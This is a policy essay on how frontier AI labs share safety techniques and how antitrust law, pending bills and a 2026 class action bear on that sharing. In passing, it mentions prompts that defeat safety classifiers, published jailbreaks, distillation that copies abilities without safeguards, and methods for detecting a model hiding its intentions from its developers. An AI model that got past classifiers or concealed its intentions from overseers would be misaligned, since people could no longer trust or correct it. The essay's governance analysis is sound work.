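The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement has several of the features that made earlier exchanges work. The forum acts as the intermediary, only its six members take part, and they may use what they receive only for listed purposes. The forum has published three accounts of the arrangement, listed in its *FMF Information Sharing*, but not the agreement itself. Outsiders therefore can't check what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

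The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses is broader than its list of what members may share. The nine permitted uses include improving monitoring and creating artificial training data to fix known safety gaps, but the shared information must concern a danger. For example, one member could describe a prompt that defeats its classifier, and another could train its own classifier on thousands of variations of that prompt.

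Some exchanges began with published work. The Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI released reports on people misusing its models, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This modest service made sure that the right teams learned of papers they might have missed.

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum described guidance and test data it had developed with shared information, to help labs handle biology and computer security questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. A biology student and an attacker may ask the same question, so these materials resemble what Lab A's team knows about choosing a threshold. The forum also plans to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish, which could pass on more of the practical detail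 that papers leave out.

The forum's members also have a commercial reason to share methods against a common opponent. A post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. These are working techniques, and each company presumably developed its own at some expense. But a lab loses little by helping a competitor stop the copying, because both want to keep the same outsiders from catching up.

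This cooperation also has a safety rationale. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the forum's executive director told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. But this example of cooperation doesn't show that labs would be as willing to share a classifier that makes a rival's chatbot more attractive to customers.

Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they give to agencies could become public. The 2015 act resolves the antitrust and public records issues for cyber threats while it is in force. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in an exchange triggers mandatory incident reporting to a regulator. Airlines and pilots had the same fear about the FAA.

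The forum's most obvious limit is its membership, and it plans to expand first to other frontier developers. A small lab that uses an open model may need help more than Microsoft does, but it has little secret knowledge to share in return and fewer staff to protect the secrets it receives. Universities are even harder to admit because their researchers need to publish, but they could use a version of the forum's test data that leaves out the most dangerous questions.

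### Joint testing and government partners

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they avoided Arrow's problem by exchanging access to models instead of methods. Each lab ran its own tests and could judge the answers itself, so neither had to disclose a technique and trust the other to pay for it.

Such access also needs a clear purpose, because the same Claude account could be used for safety evaluations or to build a competing product. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used it in breach of Anthropic's terms, which barred customers from building competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

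*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a memorandum, announced in December 2025, under which Google DeepMind offers the institute access to its proprietary models, data and ideas. The two organisations plan joint research on monitoring a model's reasoning, on harm to users' wellbeing and on AI's economic effects. They also plan technical discussions, which can convey knowledge that never gets into a paper.

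The institute could act as an intermediary because it has tested several companies' models. If it found the same weakness in two companies' models, it could warn both companies without telling either how the other's model works. MITRE does something similar for airlines. But the institute would need DeepMind's permission to pass on a DeepMind technique. Isaac and Larter promise joint publications but don't describe a right for other labs to receive unpublished ideas.

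The institute's staff will also learn general lessons from this work that they can apply when advising the next company. This may be the most realistic way for DeepMind's experience to reach a smaller lab, although it depends on which companies the institute has time to help.

### Cooperation in late 2026

OpenAI disclosed more direct cooperation in September 2026, when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He didn't say what the three companies were sharing. They might have been comparing incidents, agreeing on tests or teaching each other methods, which would have very different effects on the spread of techniques.

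Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping each other with safety. The precedent is encouraging, but airlines send their data to an independent body, have statutory protection against some disclosures and share under written rules. OpenAI has announced none of these arrangements for its work with Anthropic and Google. Without rules, the exchange could end as soon as one company thought another was gaining more from it.

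Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver, but a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would provide a narrow one. The bill covers information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Much of this information is again about dangers, though the bill might also cover methods for preventing them.

Two weeks after Lehane's remarks, President Trump announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord's four commitments give no company a right to inspect a competitor or learn its methods.

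The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which fits a system where each works on safety separately. The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

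In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists no deadline for sharing between companies. But the auditors may spread some knowledge indirectly. A firm that audits three labs will learn which kinds of monitoring work, and it can use that general skill at each lab while keeping the labs' particular methods secret.

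In an earlier, more ambitious agreement with the White House, seven companies promised in July 2023 to share information about managing AI risks with others in the industry, governments, civil society and academia, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). The Frontier Model Forum, which four of those companies founded later that month, has carried out some of the promised sharing between companies, but universities and nonprofits have received much less.

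In the November 2026 *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format and create a public repository. The repository could contain protocols for attacking models, testing tools and the results of stress tests. A university could use such tools immediately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face signed the declaration, but Google and Meta did not.

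The declaration's weakness is that each participant can decide what is too sensitive to publish. Lab A could share the overall score from a test and withhold the method, or publish a method it no longer uses. The signatories recognize the value of AI companies sharing information about serious incidents with each other, but promise only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

Small labs have reason to care about the rules for joining a safety exchange as well as its rules for secrecy. In August 2026, the White House negotiated a separate framework for reviewing frontier models, and smaller labs were unhappy that it was private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A safety exchange could cause similar resentment if a government or a large customer began to expect methods that only the exchange's members were allowed to learn.

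### Putting Lab A's knowledge into an exchange

If Lab A belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and warned the other members about the weakness in its safeguards, the nonprofit would still not find out unless a member told it separately.

Lab A could add the unpublished settings that fixed the weakness, but the agreement's public scope doesn't clearly cover settings unconnected to a known danger. A broader exchange would let Lab A trade its settings for another lab's monitoring method, with the forum checking both before releasing either.

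Visits like INPO's would be a better way to share the failed approaches. If an engineer from Lab A spent a week with another lab's classifier team, she might see that the team was about to repeat the four-month mistake and explain why the approach wouldn't work. The host team could ask questions that a written report wouldn't answer. Lab A would have to agree in advance what its engineer could discuss, but it could keep the code and customers' conversations on its own servers.

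Such an exchange would also help the researcher change jobs. If Lab A had already given its settings to the rival for use in safeguards, she could explain them to her new colleagues for the same purpose with much less risk of a trade secret claim. She would still need to know what Lab A had shared, and her NDA might forbid her to discuss it. Lab A could solve both problems by giving departing staff a written list of the techniques it had released, the companies that had received them and the permitted uses. The list would help her at the university only if the exchange admitted universities.

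## Competition law and agreements to share

Suppose Lab A no longer objected to others using its classifier settings, and agreed with four rivals to exchange safety techniques every few months. None of the five could then sue another for using a technique shared under the agreement. But competition law protects customers and potential competitors, whose rights the labs can't waive.

In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts read it as covering only unreasonable restraints. The Department of Justice can prosecute the most serious cases as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring civil cases, and a private plaintiff who wins damages recovers three times its losses.

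Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab doesn't break it by publishing a method, deciding alone to hold back a model, or hiring the researcher from Lab A. But labs that share secrets might be tempted to promise not to recruit each other's safety staff, to stop anyone from leaving with what a partner had revealed. That promise would be legally much riskier than sharing the secrets. In 2010 Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies settled a Justice Department case over promises not to approach each other's employees, and four of the six later paid $415 million to settle a class action.

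### How courts judge an agreement

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, which means they don't ask whether the agreement did any good. Fixing prices, dividing up markets and limiting output are the standard examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by producing a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

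A customer suing over Lab A's exchange might argue that the five labs had stopped competing on safety. The labs would answer that their classifiers now caught more dangerous requests and blocked fewer biology students. The customer might reply that the labs could have achieved this without sharing the release dates of their next models.

Under US antitrust law, safety is not a defence in its own right. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. By that reasoning, the labs couldn't defend an agreement just by showing that it made a catastrophe less likely. They would do better to argue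 that it promotes competition, for example by improving the product for legitimate users such as biology students.

### Techniques, standards and slowdowns

Sharing a technique is the easiest kind of agreement to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* predicts that most joint testing and incident sharing would be lawful under the rule of reason, and the same should be true of exchanging methods. The main danger is that labs also learn commercially sensitive information. A lab that tests a competitor's unreleased model learns how good it is and can guess when it will go on sale, which might lead the lab to compete less hard. Sharing a technique can avoid this problem, since engineers can explain a blocking threshold without mentioning prices or release dates.

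Suppose instead that the labs adopted a common standard, and each ran the same test of whether a model gives help with pathogens before releasing it. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards too, but they look at how the participants set them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, a competing product. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the manufacturers. A test that costs several million dollars to run could similarly exclude small AI developers, whether or not the large labs intended it.

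An agreement to slow development is the most dangerous legally, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other developers should also pause work on similar models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* considers how antitrust law would treat four versions of the plan:

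- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- The labs sign a contract to pause together. A court might well find this illegal per se.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed. This is still risky, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.
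- A law requires the pause. Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

None of these versions requires one lab to teach another anything. Lab A would therefore be wise to keep any exchange of techniques in a separate contract from any agreement about pace, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other in force.

### The research act and official guidance

Congress has given joint research some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and given its present name in 1993, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times that amount. The winning side can also recover its legal fees in some cases.

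The act covers experiments, testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. Two labs that sign a contract to design jailbreak tests together would probably qualify. But the act doesn't grant immunity, and it excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or distributes its products, so most agreements to pause wouldn't be covered.

The act also excludes agreements that require a participant to share inventions made outside the venture, unless the requirement is reasonably necessary to prevent misappropriation. It would protect Lab A and Lab B if they built a new classifier together, but it might not if they promised to hand over classifiers each had already built. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason to that promise, but the labs would risk triple damages.

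There is little official guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included a safety zone for joint research if at least three independent efforts could take its place. That wouldn't have helped an exchange that included all the leading labs, and the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a plan. In 2014 the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a planned platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. Private plaintiffs could still sue after a favorable reply, but asking for one would be an easy precaution for an exchange of safety techniques.

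In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

### The carmakers' patent agreement

An American case over car pollution shows how sharing safety technology can go wrong. By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to cars, and the carmakers' trade association started a joint research program. In 1955 its members agreed to license their pollution-control patents to each other for free. They presented this as a way to get the technology into every car quickly. People now make a similar argument for sharing AI safeguards.

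In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest American carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The alleged conspiracy included the patent agreement, as well as agreements to install new devices only on a common date, to limit what each company said publicly about its own research, and to buy outsiders' patents only on terms that gave all of them access.

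The government gave examples of the resulting delay. It alleged that the carmakers could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a device that fed crankcase fumes back into the engine instead of releasing them, but agreed to wait a year. It also alleged that early in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent companies, and the approval made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. Within about two months, the carmakers announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

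Drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since most of the benefit went to other people. A company's main reason to develop a pollution-control device early was to get ahead of competitors when a state made such devices compulsory. If every company got the device for free and installed it on the same day, none could gain by moving first. A company that proved a device worked would also have made it harder for the others to tell regulators that nothing was ready.

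The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without a trial and without admitting anything. Under the consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce), they:

- could not conspire to hold back the development or installation of pollution controls;
- could not exchange unpublished technical secrets about the devices;
- could not make joint statements to regulators about emission standards unless the regulator allowed it;
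- had to license the patents covered by the 1955 agreement, without charge, to anyone who asked, and provide technical information they had exchanged under it.

Several cities and states objected to the settlement because they wanted a trial, whose findings would have helped them sue for damages. The settlement left them with allegations that no court had confirmed.

### How far the lesson applies

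The carmakers' position in the 1950s resembles that of the frontier labs. There were only a few large companies, and much of the benefit of a safeguard went to people who weren't their customers. Regulators depended on the companies to tell them what was possible. If one lab built a classifier that blocked 99% of dangerous requests, a legislature might require the same of every lab. The labs could avoid this by agreeing to deploy better classifiers only at the same time.

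But the carmakers' case doesn't show that sharing patents was enough to cause the delay. The government's most specific examples concern agreements to fit the device on common dates and to make joint statements to California. Without those agreements, a carmaker with free access to a competitor's patent could still have fitted the device a year early and advertised it. Free sharing might have weakened the companies' incentive to do research, but nobody tested how much.

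Differences in the technology also favor sharing. Carmakers had to redesign engines and retool factories to install a new device, so they could easily pass off an agreement to delay as an engineering problem. A lab can deploy a new classifier in weeks, and outside testers can check whether it works. Some safety techniques also attract customers, which gives each lab a reason to adopt them early.

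The consent decree opened the patents to everyone, including the independent device makers, but stopped the carmakers from exchanging unpublished know-how, the kind of information that matters most for AI safety. If a court imposed the same terms on the frontier labs, Lab A could publish its classifier settings but couldn't explain them privately to a rival.

Labs can reduce the competition-law risk of an exchange by leaving each member free to develop its own methods, adopt a technique as soon as it likes, announce it publicly and speak to regulators for itself. Licensing the results to outsiders on reasonable terms would also help, because the carmakers' agreement mainly benefited the companies inside it.

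The European Commission made a similar distinction in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over technical talks with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. All three could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. By agreeing on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, they assured each other that none would try to exceed the legal requirement. The Commission didn't object to their agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

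EU law automatically exempts many joint research agreements from its ban on anticompetitive agreements. Under Regulation 2023/1066, competitors generally qualify if their combined market share is at most 25% and they all have access to the results. Five frontier labs would probably exceed that share. They could still argue that their agreement's benefits outweighed its harm to competition, but they would have to assess this themselves. The UK has a similar exemption.

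### The Banks and Schiff bill

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would create two antitrust exemptions. One would cover exchanges of information or assistance about listed AI security risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The other would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks.

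| | Exchanging information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required, in writing |
| Express ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Who has to prove that the exemption applies | The companies | The companies |

"Assistance" includes software, data and personnel, so Lab A could lend an engineer to another lab as well as send it a document. The recipient must use the help for security and have reasonable controls to limit other uses. The attorney general could still seek an injunction if the cooperation seemed likely to increase the overall risk.

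The sponsors emphasize sharing and foreign threats. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as protection against Chinese espionage, lists Google among its supporters, and doesn't mention that companies could agree to slow their own development. It says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and boycotts, but in the bill's text, the prohibition applies only to the first exemption.

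Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Tim Schnabel runs the Law Reform Institute, which drafted a similar exemption in 2025.

In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a version of the exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His text required companies to notify both the FTC and the attorney general before coordinating a delay, and let either seek an injunction. Under the Senate bill, only the Justice Department receives notice and can seek an injunction. Latta and eight colleagues then introduced a companion to the Senate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee.

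In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill. In mid-November, antitrust specialists were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption at all.

### The argument over slowing down

Most of the 2026 dispute concerns the second exemption, on slowing development. On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is to give outside evaluators continuous access to a lab's work. This needs no agreement with competitors, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government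 support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei thought the companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation.

The two companies may not disagree much about the law. If OpenAI meant joint testing and exchanges of safety methods, it was probably right that it needed no waiver. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress are much closer to the pausing contract that a court might find illegal per se. Outsiders can't tell which kind of agreement Altman had in mind.

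Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration was dismissive, calling the request "moat-digging", which implies that the companies want to keep competitors out.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already given a reason to be skeptical in August, when he said competition among model developers looked healthy and cited their almost weekly releases (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). A coordinated slowdown would probably make those releases less frequent. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ferguson has since become a vice chairman of the White House's AI task force, and that in October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic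 over recent security incidents in a consumer protection investigation.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They want a structure for safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Their suspicion has some historical basis, since the carmakers also said their cooperation served the public. But a company can be right that a slowdown would reduce the risk of a disaster even if it also benefits from one.

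For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. It published their answers anonymously in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from antitrust agencies, such as faster replies to companies that ask about a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law, and another preferred regulating the developers directly. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

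One contributor objected to letting agencies weigh safety against harm to competition at all, citing National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). This is a strong argument against relying on the rule of reason for an agreement to slow development. It is much weaker against an agreement to share safety techniques, because better safeguards improve the products and a court could count that as a benefit to competition.

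### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a proposed class action in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs think a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable. No judge had ruled on the claims when CBS News and Stan described the case that month.

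The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the engineers' case they don't need to.

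Proving an agreement will be harder. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Several executives who say that AI should develop more slowly could be taking part in a public debate. OpenAI's confirmation that it was working with two competitors on safety is better evidence of an agreement, but not of one about the pace of development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement had slowed improvements or was about to.

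Even a weak case could discourage labs from exchanging techniques. If the judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand records of the companies' safety talks, including discussions of classifiers and monitoring. A lab's lawyers might then keep engineers out of such talks or tell them to write less down. Following the plaintiffs' logic, the lawyers might also advise against asking publicly whether an exchange is legal, even though a careful company should ask.

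### Sharing techniques under the bill

Few people in the dispute have argued that labs should be barred from teaching each other how to block dangerous requests. To help techniques spread without settling the argument about pace, Congress could pass the Senate bill's first exemption and drop the second.

The first exemption would cover Lab A's settings for blocking questions about pathogens, and probably also a method for detecting when a model is hiding its intentions from its developers. It wouldn't cover most work on self-harm or hate speech, because neither is a listed security risk. Universities and nonprofits could take part, because the bill isn't limited to AI companies.

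Labs might still hesitate to rely on it. They would have to prove that they shared the information almost entirely for security, but a better classifier also pleases customers. In a close case, Lab A might be safer defending the exchange under the rule of reason, where that commercial benefit counts in its favor.

The exemption could protect companies from antitrust suits, but the researcher's NDA would still stop her from explaining Lab A's settings to the nonprofit.
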